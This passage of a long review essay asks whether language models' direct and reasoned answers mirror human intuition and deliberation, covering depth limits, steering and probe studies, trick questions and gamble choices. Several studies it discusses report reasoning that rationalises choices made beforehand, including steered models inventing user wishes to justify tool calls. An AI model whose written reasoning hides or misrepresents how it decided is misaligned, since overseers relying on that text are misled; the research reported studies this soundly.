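so that even slightly more steps solve strictly more problems. Their proof supposes that the extra steps didn't help at some level. By padding the inputs with dummy symbols, they show that the steps wouldn't help at the next level up either, or the one after that, until this contradicts a classical theorem that computers can solve more with more time. From n steps upwards, then, there is no natural place to draw a line between two systems.

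A better place to draw a line is between no steps and n steps, because transformers that take n steps can solve problems outside TC⁰ if the conjecture is right. One could fairly call this a difference in kind, since the network can solve new kinds of problems, but it solves them by repeating the same process. Similarly, a cashier can't total two hundred prices in a single step, but uses the same addition as for two.

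The limit on direct answers is also less severe in practice than "fixed depth" may suggest. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a problem equivalent to following an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of rotations. Without writing anything, a two-layer network could follow about 8 rotations, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. Networks that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were right at every length up to 128. Accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, the level expected from guessing, when the researchers replaced the written orientations with filler, random tokens or a template, so the extra tokens helped only because of their content.

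He and colleagues also tried this on four full-sized open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points. They describe all their results as exactly what the theorems predict, which is too strong for this one. Nobody knows the best a single pass could do on MATH-500, so the drop shows how much these models relied on their text, but it doesn't show that a single pass couldn't have managed without it. The same uncertainty applies to preferences. Choosing between surnames and metaphors might take many dependent steps or hardly any, and no theorem covers the question.

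### The features of the two systems, one by one

The analogy fits best on working memory, which Evans and Stanovich use to define Type 2 processing. Written reasoning lets a network store a result from layer 40 where layer 1 can use it, which isn't possible when it answers directly. But the contrast is narrower than in people, because a direct answer can also draw on the whole prompt at once, often thousands of tokens and far more than a person can keep in mind. Evans, in *In two minds*, describes System 2 as constrained by the capacity of working memory, whereas a model's written text doesn't fade after a few seconds and can hold more than a handful of items.

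Both modes have autonomy, the defining feature of Type 1 processing. Every forward pass runs automatically once it has its input, whether it produces the letter "B" or the three-hundredth word of an argument. People can at least sometimes decide for themselves to stop and think. In a model with a switch between the modes, a user or developer makes that decision, though the model's output then determines how long the reasoning lasts.

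*Intuition and Reason*, a reassessment of dual-process theories, follows Stanovich in treating cognitive decoupling, or supposing things one doesn't believe, as the central feature of Type 2 processing. Nothing in a transformer limits decoupling to written reasoning. For example, a prompt can begin "Suppose that all cats could fly" and ask for a one-letter answer. Whether the model keeps the supposition separate from fact will depend on its training and on how hard the question is. Writing may well help, because the model can label the supposition and refer back to it, but the difference would be one of degree.

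Differences in speed and seriality tend to accompany the two types of thinking without defining them, and these differences carry over to language models. A reasoned answer is slower and more serial than a direct one, which is mostly parallel. It is slower because the model generates more tokens, each of which takes about the same time. The order of events carries over less well. In people, a quick default supposedly comes first, and deliberation may replace it. A model with thinking on doesn't have to produce a direct answer before it reasons, although researchers have used probes to look for choices it may already have made.

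Evans lists two more features, and both are reversed in these models. He describes System 1 as ancient and shared with other animals, and System 2 as recent. Qwen3's developers trained the model first to reason at length and then to answer without reasoning, so its non-thinking mode is the newer one. Evans also reports that System 2 is correlated with general intelligence. In the four open models that He and colleagues tested on MATH-500, the share of problems solved with the reasoning replaced by filler ranged from 13% to 33% and was highest in the largest model, while the share that depended on the reasoning stayed roughly constant. In this group the single pass improved with size, though four models are too few to establish a rule.

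### System 2 made out of System 1

The analogy looks better if System 2 isn't a separate system in people either. Kaj Sotala argued that it isn't in his 2019 post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*. On his account, slow thinking is a series of quick operations, and working memory holds each result for the next one to use.

Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in her head may work out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. Each fact comes to mind quickly, much as the answer to 2 + 2 does. The task is slow because she has to retrieve several facts, and effortful because she has to remember the 340 while she works out the 68.

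Sotala, quoted on the page *dual process theory system 1 and system 2*, also says that deliberation corrects a bias only when people know that their automatic response is wrong and have learned a rule for fixing it. Someone who has learned a bad rule could therefore deliberate and replace a right answer with a wrong one.

This describes a transformer rather well. The network has one learned operation, the forward pass, and the text holds the results. But defending the analogy this way means giving up the claim that fast and slow thinking differ in kind. If deliberation consists of intuitive steps, then finding the same arrangement in a model is evidence that its direct and reasoned answers come from one process.

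Another defence is that the analogy only describes function, and that answering directly takes less compute than reasoning first but is less capable, whatever happens inside the model. Roitman's "conceptual analogy" and the marketing of Jev both use the analogy this way. Jev is a "System One" model released in September 2026 that gives a probability for every possible answer in a single pass. He et al. treat Jev as a reasoning model whose reasoning is empty. They conclude that it should do well at sorting and routing, but that no amount of training could make it do better than guessing on problems like the rotation one once the list is long enough.

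That conclusion is useful, but it follows from the depth of the network and would be the same if Jev had another name. A functional analogy supports only the predictions that follow from the function the two things share. Having few steps implies that direct answers will go wrong on long calculations, but not that they are candid, impulsive, or biased in the ways people's quick answers are. Those claims about behaviour have to be tested separately.

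Within System 2, psychologists distinguish the ability to reason from the inclination to do it. The blog post *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)* lists what psychologists think makes some people better reasoners than others, including fluid intelligence, which the post attributes to working memory, and a tendency to reflect when a problem comes up. Studies of how models learn to reason have found a similar difference between being able to carry out reasoning steps and using them at the right time.

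### Evidence that the modes share their machinery

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) investigates what thinking models have learned by trying to build them out of the base models they started from. The researchers used nine pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and the thinking model that developers had made from it by further training. They sorted the sentences of the thinking model's reasoning into a small number of categories, such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations, a technique called steering.

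They then had the base model write solutions to maths problems. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the thinking model's activations determined which vector to add. The researchers measured success as the share of the performance gap that this hybrid closed:

recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

On the school problems of GSM8K, one base model with 32 billion parameters got 69.5% right by itself and 95.5% with the vectors. Its thinking counterpart got 97.2%, so the vectors recovered about 94% of the gap. On the harder problems of MATH-500, they recovered about 60% of the gap between the same two models. For the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewards for correct answers, the vectors recovered an average of about 76% of the gap across three sets of problems. The researchers needed to steer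 only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. Vectors pointing in random directions made the base model worse, so the improvement didn't come from simply disturbing it.

For the four distilled models, which learned by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model, the average was only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues think that distillation teaches new kinds of step, though they allow that their method may have failed to find the right vectors. The title also overstates the result, even for the other models. The thinking model ran alongside the base model throughout and determined where to steer it and in which direction, and its predictions had helped to train the vectors. The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning mostly taught these models when to use steps that the base model could already carry out. Even if distillation does add new steps, it wouldn't give a model two systems,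 because in a model with a switch the new steps are in the same weights that produce the direct answers.

Models can still reason when thinking is switched off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B on AIME24, a hard mathematics competition for school students. The model averaged 11,394 tokens per problem and got 63% right with thinking on, compared with 4,062 tokens and 24% with thinking off. The replies with thinking off included "wait", "hmm" and similar words 184 times. Across three sets of problems, a model used as a judge found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the replies that three Qwen3 models gave with thinking off.

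Wang and colleagues call this a leak from one mode into the other. Some of it may be the model following instructions, because the one prompt they print asks it to "reason step by step". Their comparison model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has no thinking mode, and they say it answers without reasoning. Yet it wrote 1,729 tokens per problem on the same competition, and those tokens were probably intermediate reasoning.

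A better-controlled experiment in the same paper does show that training in one mode affects the other, as one would expect if both use the same weights. The researchers trained copies of one base model on reasoned solutions, on brief solutions, or on a mixture of both. When asked for brief solutions to MATH-500, the copy trained only on brief solutions wrote 430 tokens on average and never used words like "wait". The copy trained on the mixture wrote 2,971 tokens on average and used such words 64,622 times over the whole test. A training recipe designed to separate the modes reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it. Turning thinking off therefore doesn't guarantee a direct answer. Researchers comparing the two conditions can be sure of one only if they make the answer the first token.

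Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, looked for a boundary between intuitive and analytical styles and didn't find one. They collected 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive answer and an analytical one, and trained models to favour one style or the other. They also trained seven models on blends of the two. As the share of analytical answers rose, accuracy rose steadily on arithmetic and fell steadily on common-sense questions, with no sudden jump. On one set of addition and subtraction problems, a Llama model trained towards the analytical style got 89.9% right, compared with 80.8% for its intuitive counterpart. On a set of common-sense questions, the analytical model got 60.9% right and the intuitive one 68.2%.

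This is weaker evidence for a single process than it appears. Averages over many questions can change smoothly even if the model switches abruptly on each question, and blended training data would tend to produce blended averages under almost any theory. The two styles also have little to do with how much a model writes before answering. The researchers matched the two sets of training answers for length, at about 82 and 84 tokens, and mostly had GPT-4o write them. In one "System 1" answer, a diet is "obviously effective" because celebrities follow it. A model trained on such answers learns to imitate hasty reasoning, which it can do at any length.

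### Turning reasoned answers into direct ones

If the modes share their weights, it should be possible to move an ability from one to the other, and researchers have been doing so for some years. Ziabari and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues (2024) on distilling System 2 into System 1. The general method is to let a model reason, keep the answers, and train a model to give them immediately. Later methods gradually remove the written steps during training, so the network learns to answer without them.

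He and colleagues have since proved a limit on how far this can go. Suppose that a process with a fixed number of passes can imitate a model's written reasoning with an error of η, where 0 means that its text is statistically indistinguishable from the model's and 1 means that the two never overlap. Then

accuracy with reasoning − best accuracy without it ≤ η

If a model solves 90% of a set of problems by reasoning, and no single pass could solve more than 30%, a single-pass imitation must have an error of at least 0.6. Training can therefore remove padding from the reasoning, and any steps that the layers could have done in one pass, but it can't compress a long calculation in which each step depends on the last into a few tokens. For example, the small networks that tracked rotations did no better than guessing if they wrote down only every second orientation or fewer.

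A choice between two office tasks is different because it doesn't require a long calculation. The theorem doesn't rule out training a model to state, as its first token, whatever it used to choose after a page of reflection. People do something similar when they practise a rule until it becomes automatic. So a direct answer needn't be older, simpler or less considered than a reasoned one. If the model chooses the metaphors at once, it might have picked up that tendency from ordinary text or memorised the result of earlier reasoning, and the answer looks the same either way.

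### The difference that remains

Two things do distinguish a reasoned answer from a direct one. It can depend on many more steps in sequence, although how many varies with the question, and from one provider's models to another's. It also depends on text that the software picked partly at random. If z stands for a piece of reasoning, the probability of choosing the metaphors after reasoning is an average over everything the model might have written:

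P(metaphors | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(metaphors | x, z), summed over all z

A direct answer has no such average behind it, since its probability comes from a single pass over the prompt.

In the invented example, the model chose the metaphors in 7 of 20 trials with thinking on. Every piece of reasoning may have left the choice open, with about a 35% chance of the metaphors each time. Or about a third of the pieces may have led almost always to the metaphors and the rest almost always to the surnames, depending on a few words near the beginning. Both would give a win rate of 0.35, but only the first looks like a weak preference for surnames. A researcher can tell these cases apart by sampling the final answer many times from one fixed piece of reasoning, then doing the same with another.

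## Whether the choice is made before the reasoning is written

A model might also lean so strongly towards one option that its choice is fixed before it writes any reasoning. It would then only be writing a justification for that choice, much as people made up explanations for the cards they picked in Wason's puzzle. Researchers have looked for such early choices by reading and changing models' activations. Their results conflict, partly because they studied very different decisions.

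### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict something from a model's activations. To look for an early choice, the researcher runs the model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, lets it reason, and records two things each time. One is the vector x that some layer produced at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. The other is the choice y that the model eventually made, coded as 1 or 0. The most common kind of probe learns a weight for every number in the vector and predicts

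P(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x))

The researcher then tests the probe on prompts it wasn't trained on. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a randomly chosen case of one choice than to a randomly chosen case of the other. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Accuracy can mislead when one choice is rare. If a model stays silent in 87% of cases, a probe that always predicts silence is 87% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5.

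A high probe score shows that the activations at that point contain enough information to predict the choice, but not that the model uses this information or has made a decision. If a prompt offers a choice between writing ten metaphors and retyping a phone book, most people could guess what the model will pick, and the probe may be relying on the same clue. Researchers can check for this by training a second classifier on the words of the prompt alone. A low score is ambiguous too, because the information may be there in a form the probe can't detect.

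Steering tests whether a direction in the activations influences the choice. The researcher averages the vectors from cases of each choice and subtracts one average from the other:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

Adding a multiple of v to the activations in a new run, h′ = h + αv, pushes the model towards one choice, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the other. If this flips choices and an equally large push in an unrelated direction does not, the flips depend on the direction of v and not just the size of the push. But adding v at every token up to the answer may affect the answer directly, and flips would then be weak evidence of what the early activations do in an ordinary run.

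### Decisions about using a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that a model chooses before it writes its reasoning. They studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B choose between calling a tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. They used two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, which mix requests that a tool can handle with requests that it can't. Before the first reasoning token, the best probes predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. These early predictions agreed more than 80% of the time with predictions made at the end of the reasoning, which matched the model's actual choice almost perfectly.

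Some of this predictability may come from the prompts. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, so the prompt alone is enough to predict that the model won't call one. For BFCL, the researchers combined a set of requests that fit the tools with a separate set that doesn't, so a probe could do well by telling the two sets apart. Their main results don't compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the prompt, so it is unclear how much of the probe's score reflects a decision and how much reflects the model having understood the request.

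They then steered both models with a vector computed from the activations before the reasoning. At the strongest setting, the vector changed these shares of Qwen3-4B's choices:

| Benchmark and direction of push | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, away from the tool | 49% | 18% |
| When2Call, towards the tool | 62% | 29% |
| BFCL, away from the tool | 26% | 20% |
| BFCL, towards the tool | 53% | 27% |

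A breakdown elsewhere in the paper counts 45 flips out of 100 where the table gives 49%. GLM-Z1-9B, tested only with thinking on, flipped in 11% and 21% of cases on When2Call and in 58% and 79% on BFCL. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task caused no flips.

If deliberation checks a first impulse, a model should be harder to push off course when it reasons than when it answers at once. But Qwen3-4B was easier to push with thinking on in all four comparisons. This is only weak evidence against the idea that written reasoning works as a check, because the test wasn't fair. Esakkiraja and colleagues added the vector while the model processed the prompt and again at every token it wrote. With thinking on, they therefore added it hundreds more times, and each addition could change text that the model then read back. Even reasoning that normally checks a first impulse might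 fail under those conditions. A better test would add the vector only at the end of the prompt, not during the reasoning.

Steering also tended to flip choices that the model had originally reasoned about at greater length. On When2Call, Qwen3-4B had originally written an average of 537 tokens before the tool calls that steering prevented, and 208 before those it did not prevent. Flipped choices had longer original reasoning in seven of the eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, and in the eighth the lengths were about equal. Perhaps the model was nearly undecided in these cases. If so, steering changed close decisions more often than settled ones.

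The steered reasoning often supported the new choice. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared it with the original reasoning and sorted the changes into six categories. When the vector pushed Qwen3-4B into calling a tool on When2Call, the two judges agreed on 58 flips and classed 53 of them as inventing facts, values or wishes that the user hadn't expressed. In one example, the user writes "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. The model explains that it can't play the song when it isn't steered, but with steering it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100.

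Esakkiraja and colleagues call this rationalisation. Some of it may follow from the task, because a model that calls a tool without the necessary details has to make them up, and the category includes made-up default values. When the vector pushed the other way, the judges agreed about 27 flips. They found no invention in them and classed 18 as longer hedging. In one published example, the model gives up on finding a hair salon in Pleasanton after a long passage about whether the user should have named the state.

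### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, as they answered multiple-choice questions. They estimated the final answer at each point in the reasoning by training probes on the activations up to that point, by cutting the reasoning off and making the model answer at once, and by having another model read the text so far and name the answer that text indicated, if any.

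On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the reader could infer the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch between the probe and the reader as the difference in their rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 0.417 on the recall questions to 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, it fell only by about half, from 0.435 to 0.227.

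Reasoning has been called performative when it continues as if the question were open after the model has become confident. In one example, the probe is over 90% confident about the meaning of "New World Order" before the reasoning begins, yet the model goes through all four options three times. In a question about Python, by contrast, the reasoning corrects an early answer, as deliberation is supposed to. The probe grows confident in an answer that suits Python 2, then changes when the model notes that the question is about Python 3.

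Which questions are easy depends on the model. On the same recall questions, the probe for the full DeepSeek-R1 was accurate almost from the start of the reasoning, while the probe for a version with 1.5 billion parameters began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half.

The paper's abstract also claims that backtracking and sudden realisations occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence, but they made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the rest. A "wait" in the text is therefore weak evidence of doubt.

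*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared four yes-or-no tasks in five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The prompts ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activations at the colon. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Task | Change in accuracy with reasoning, in points | AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|
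| Spotting anachronisms | −10.4 to +11.8 | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Judging whether conduct is socially acceptable | −1.4 to +2.6 | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | +7.4 to +11.2 | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | −0.2 to +24.2 | 0.688 to 0.878 |

Cox and colleagues conclude that on the logic task, where reasoning helped most, the models work out the answer while they reason. This conclusion fits the differences between tasks better than the differences between models. On the logic task, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, but its answers were also the most predictable before it reasoned, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least predictable answers. A better model may both make better first guesses and gain more from reasoning.

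They also replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with reasoning that contained a mistake and pointed to the opposite answer changed more answers, including over half of those about anachronisms in every model. So a model may not need its reasoning to reach an answer, but may still follow different reasoning when someone supplies it.

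Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering equally hard in a random orthogonal direction. Some of the steered reasoning contained an invented premise, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", and some had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues argue that in the second case the answer can't have come from the text. But they too steered at every token after the prompt, including the answer, and they concede that this may have changed the answer directly. In the one reasoning model they tried, a probe had some success predicting the answer in advance, but steering rarely changed it.

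### Choices that take shape in the text

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used puzzles whose wording doesn't hint at the answer. Each puzzle names several candidates, each once and in the same role, and the model has to follow rules to find the right one. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them with thinking off but with instructions to write out a rationale. At the end of the prompt, a probe identified the model's final answer 17.8% of the time, when chance was 18.0%. Halfway through the rationale, the probe's accuracy was still only 18.1%.

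The probe could identify the answer reliably only just before the model wrote it. Its accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion and 85.7% one token before. This rise could reflect a decision, or only that the model was about to write a name, which requires activations that lead to that name whether or not it is the model's conclusion. To separate these explanations, Han and colleagues examined the token before the rationale first mentioned a wrong candidate, in cases where the right one hadn't come up yet. One probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time. Another, trained on the same activations, identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance.

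A probe could also fail because it is too weak, so the researchers inserted the answer into the activations, and the probe detected it even at a tenth of full strength. This rules out a probe that can't detect the answer at all, but the model might represent its answer in some other form.

They also report a result that points the other way. On ordinary MMLU questions, using Qwen3-8B with thinking turned on, a probe could predict the model's final answer before the reasoning had mentioned any of the options, with accuracy 40 percentage points above the baseline. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it wasn't simply finding the correct answer. The model, the task, the type of probe and the positions all differed from the puzzle experiment, and Han and colleagues don't claim to know which change reversed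 the result.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) examines the decision to speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. Before Qwen3-8B began to reason, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a classifier given only the words. The probe's AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and reached 0.976 at the end.

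The last figure is weak evidence about timing, because by then the text may contain a sentence such as "I should stay silent". The flat stretch before it is more informative, but it comes from only 196 short extracts, and on complete conversations Mendi and Bent did find a modest early signal beyond the words. They also trained a version of the model to decide at once. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted that version's decision with an AUROC of 0.997, so this kind of probe can detect a decision there if the model has already made one.

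The reasoning clearly changed what the original model did. With thinking off, the model spoke up at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With thinking on, this fell to 23.2%, but the share of moments when it should have spoken and didn't rose from 2.6% to 57.9%. The content of the reasoning accounts for only part of this change. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler changed even more, so the remaining real text pulled decisions towards the ones the model made after its full reasoning. Mendi and Bent call this effect modest.

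Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested how much the written reasoning influences the choice by moving it from one decision to another. Their model, gpt-oss-20b, crosses a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it reasons before every step. They attached the beginning of the reasoning for one step to the prompt for another, where the model had gone in a different direction, and then made it choose. Over 396 such pairs, the direction the model had originally taken at the step the reasoning came from had an average probability between 0.598 and 0.673, depending on how much text they moved. The direction it had originally taken at the step the prompt came from averaged between 0.129 and 0.165.

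Transplanting only the first tenth of the reasoning was enough, even though the model gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35 over the first tenth of its own reasoning. This may be because reasoning about a grid often begins by describing the position. If the transplanted text puts the player somewhere else, the model may be acting on that position and not on a decision in the text. Okcu and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by adding a single sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that choice when the probability of its eventual move was still below 0.7, and switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed its choice in 9.6% of cases.

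They also made the model choose a move at many points in its unedited reasoning. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through. When the model clearly stated a move in the text, it usually did so long after its preference had settled, with a median delay of 523 tokens. Much of the second half of the reasoning may therefore have been rationalisation, even though the text strongly influenced the choice in this study.

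### What might reconcile the results

The most plausible explanation is that an early choice is readable when the model can make it in one pass through the network, since a probe can't find an answer that the network hasn't worked out yet. One pass is probably enough to recall a fact or notice that no tool fits. It doesn't seem to be enough for the puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B, which Han and colleagues also tested, solved 17.8% of them when it answered directly, no better than guessing, and 51.1% when it wrote a rationale.

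But a model may not choose in a single pass, even if one is sufficient in principle. Mendi and Bent's retrained model decided, without reasoning, whether to speak, so the original model's network was deep enough to do the same. The original model's decision could still depend on its written reasoning because the model hadn't learned to decide well without reasoning.

Clues in the prompts probably account for some of the remaining disagreement. Mendi and Bent found that decisions looked more predictable in advance when they mixed examples from different sources than when they compared similar ones. Testing only among similar examples might also lower the scores for tool use, particularly on BFCL. Prompt clues are less likely to explain the MMLU result from Han and colleagues, where the probe also predicted the model's wrong answers.

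The type and position of a probe also affect what it can detect. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary probes, which read one token at a time, performed near chance on their questions, while probes that could draw on all the earlier tokens succeeded. The last token of a prompt plays much the same role every time, but a token halfway through the reasoning could be any word. This variation may be why the probes for tool use did worse shortly after the reasoning began, which Esakkiraja and colleagues attributed to uncertainty. It could also have hidden a decision forming during the flat stretch in the conversation study.

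A model can also lean towards an answer early and still be strongly influenced by the reasoning it then writes. It will tend to write reasoning that rationalises that leaning, and may then rely on the reasoning when it answers. Removing the reasoning would change the answer little, because the leaning remains, but replacing it with an argument for the other side would have a much larger effect, which is what Cox and colleagues found with anachronisms.

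### What this means for preferences

None of these studies asked a model which of two tasks it would rather do. Nearly all the questions had a correct answer. The questions about social conduct come closest to questions of value, but they also had an answer key, and judging an action acceptable is different from wanting to do it. Okcu and colleagues measure what they call action preferences, but these are the probabilities of moves towards a goal the researchers set.

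For a preference question, repeated trials can show part of the answer without any probe. The activations at the end of a prompt depend only on the prompt, so they are the same every time the researcher repeats it. Take the invented 7 out of 20 for the metaphors again, and suppose the order of the two options made no difference. Nothing in the early activations could then distinguish those 7 trials from the other 13, and the best possible prediction would be the surnames every time, which is right 65% of the time. In general, if the model chooses an option with probability p after a given prompt, no prediction made before the reasoning can be right more often than

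max(p, 1 − p)

If the order did matter, and the model chose the metaphors seven times out of ten in one order and never in the other, the early activations could predict 17 of the 20 choices, but mostly because they encode which option came first.

A model that chooses the surnames every time might have settled on them before writing its reasoning. It might also reach them by reasoning each time, just as multiplying 17 by 24 correctly always gives 408. To find out which, a researcher could replace the reasoning with filler in some trials and with an argument for the metaphors in others, then count how often the choice changes.

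## Whether the two modes behave like human intuition and deliberation

The analogy also implies that a model's direct answers, like intuitions, should contain the mistakes people make when they answer quickly, and that written reasoning, like deliberation, should remove them. Evans and Stanovich would not guarantee that deliberation removes these mistakes even in people. Researchers have tested these predictions in language models with trick questions, gambles, economic games and a simulated grocery shop.

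Many of the tests compare a conversational model with a separate reasoning model, so any difference may come from training. A cleaner test keeps the weights fixed and changes only whether the model reasons before answering.

### Trick questions

The question about the bat colony is one of 200 that Hagendorff and colleagues used. They modelled 150 of them on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of deceptively easy sums. In another, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. Many people subtract and say that the camera costs 40 cents. But then the potato would cost $1.40, and the two together $1.80. If the camera costs c dollars,

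c + (c + 1.00) = 1.40, so c = 0.20

The researchers classified an answer as intuitive if it was the mistake the question tends to prompt, and any other mistake as atypical. They compared the models with about 450 people.

| | Correct | Intuitive mistake |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

Smaller and older models mostly made atypical mistakes, such as GPT-1's reply "a lot". The tempting mistake became common only once models could follow the question, and GPT-3-davinci-003 made it more often than people did.

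The two ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working, which seems to support the analogy. Hagendorff and colleagues then varied how much working individual models wrote out. When they told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, its intuitive mistakes fell from 80% to 29%, as the analogy predicts. But correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because other mistakes replaced more than half of the intuitive mistakes that disappeared.

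The opposite change, asking for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, is more damaging to the analogy. ChatGPT-4 was still right 88% of the time, and ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before. Their direct answers mostly lacked the human error that the analogy predicts.

Hagendorff and colleagues call this a well-developed intuition, and suggest that the newer models were probably trained on similar questions. All the questions about doubling have the same solution, the total time minus one unit. GPT-3-davinci-003's accuracy on these rose from 12% to 92% when the prompt included seven solved examples. Familiarity is a weaker explanation for the results on the other 50 questions, which contain a false assumption, such as asking where on their bodies whales have their gills. ChatGPT-4 identified the false assumption in 88% of them without writing any reasoning first, compared with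 26% for people. By 2023, then, intuitive mistakes were more closely tied to older models than to answering without written reasoning.

### Reasoning models and conversational models on the same gambles

Choices between gambles are closer to preferences, because people can reasonably differ about how much risk to take. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, put such choices to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. They built all of them from three pairs:

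| Option A | Expected payoff | Option B | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 33 | 34% chance of 96 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 for certain | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 0.70 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which the same amounts were losses. Some questions stated the probabilities, while others listed only 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. With both orders of the options and three instructions about explaining the choice, there were 324 questions, and each model received every question ten times.

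The researchers compared everyone with *economicus*, an imaginary chooser that always takes the option with the higher expected payoff. It would choose A, A and B when the amounts are gains, and B, B and A when they are losses. To measure how alike two choosers were, the researchers found the share of trials in which each picked a given option for each question, then correlated the two sets of shares.

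The seven frontier models formed two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues call reasoning models, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with *economicus*. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations below 0.5 with it. Correlations between models in the same group were above 0.8, while those between models in different groups were typically about 0.6 or lower.

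The models built to reason came closer to a standard of rational choice, which fits the analogy. But the conversational models mostly didn't resemble people, as they should have if the analogy held. Of the seven, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with people, at 0.42. People's correlation with *economicus* was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from it. The conversational models departed from it too, but largely on different questions.

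One of those departures was sensitivity to order. Swapping the two options often changed the conversational models' choices but hardly changed the reasoning models' choices. People were much closer to the reasoning models. A direct answer that depends on which option came first therefore shows a weakness in the model that human intuition does not share.

Ge and colleagues report the same pattern for framing, meaning whether the amounts are gains or losses, but the way they measured it makes this result hard to interpret. If p is the share of trials in which someone chooses a given option, their score for one pair is

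1 − |p(gains) − (1 − p(losses))|

The consistency score is highest when choices among losses mirror choices among gains, as they do for *economicus*. But people are known to take a sure gain and gamble to avoid a sure loss, which is also a mirror image, so the textbook human framing effect would get the highest possible score. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would get the highest possible score on both consistency and the measure of order. The people in the study were less decisive than the models, which may have raised their scores on both measures.

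The lists of past payoffs widened the gap between the groups. All seven frontier models moved away from *economicus* when they saw lists instead of probabilities, and the conversational models moved much further. They also came to resemble people more, while people themselves moved towards *economicus*. The conversational models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the difficulty wasn't simply the length of the lists. A short list can make the worse gamble look better by chance.

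To describe the choices in more detail, Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory, a standard account of how people weigh risks. It values a gain of x at x^σ, adjusts the probabilities, and combines them into a value u for each gamble. The probability of choosing A is then

1 / (1 + e^−β(u(A) − u(B)))

where a large β means that even a small difference in value decides the matter. With stated probabilities, σ came out at 0.87 for people and for GPT-5.1 alike. For losses, β was 802 for GPT-5.1 and 0.01 for people, whose choices were therefore close to random. On this evidence, people and reasoning models differ in how noisy their choices are and have much the same attitude to risk. But the 95% interval for people's σ ran from 0.32 to 3.59, and another version of the formula fitted people with the same average error at a σ of 0.04. Three pairs of gambles are too few to settle the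 matter.

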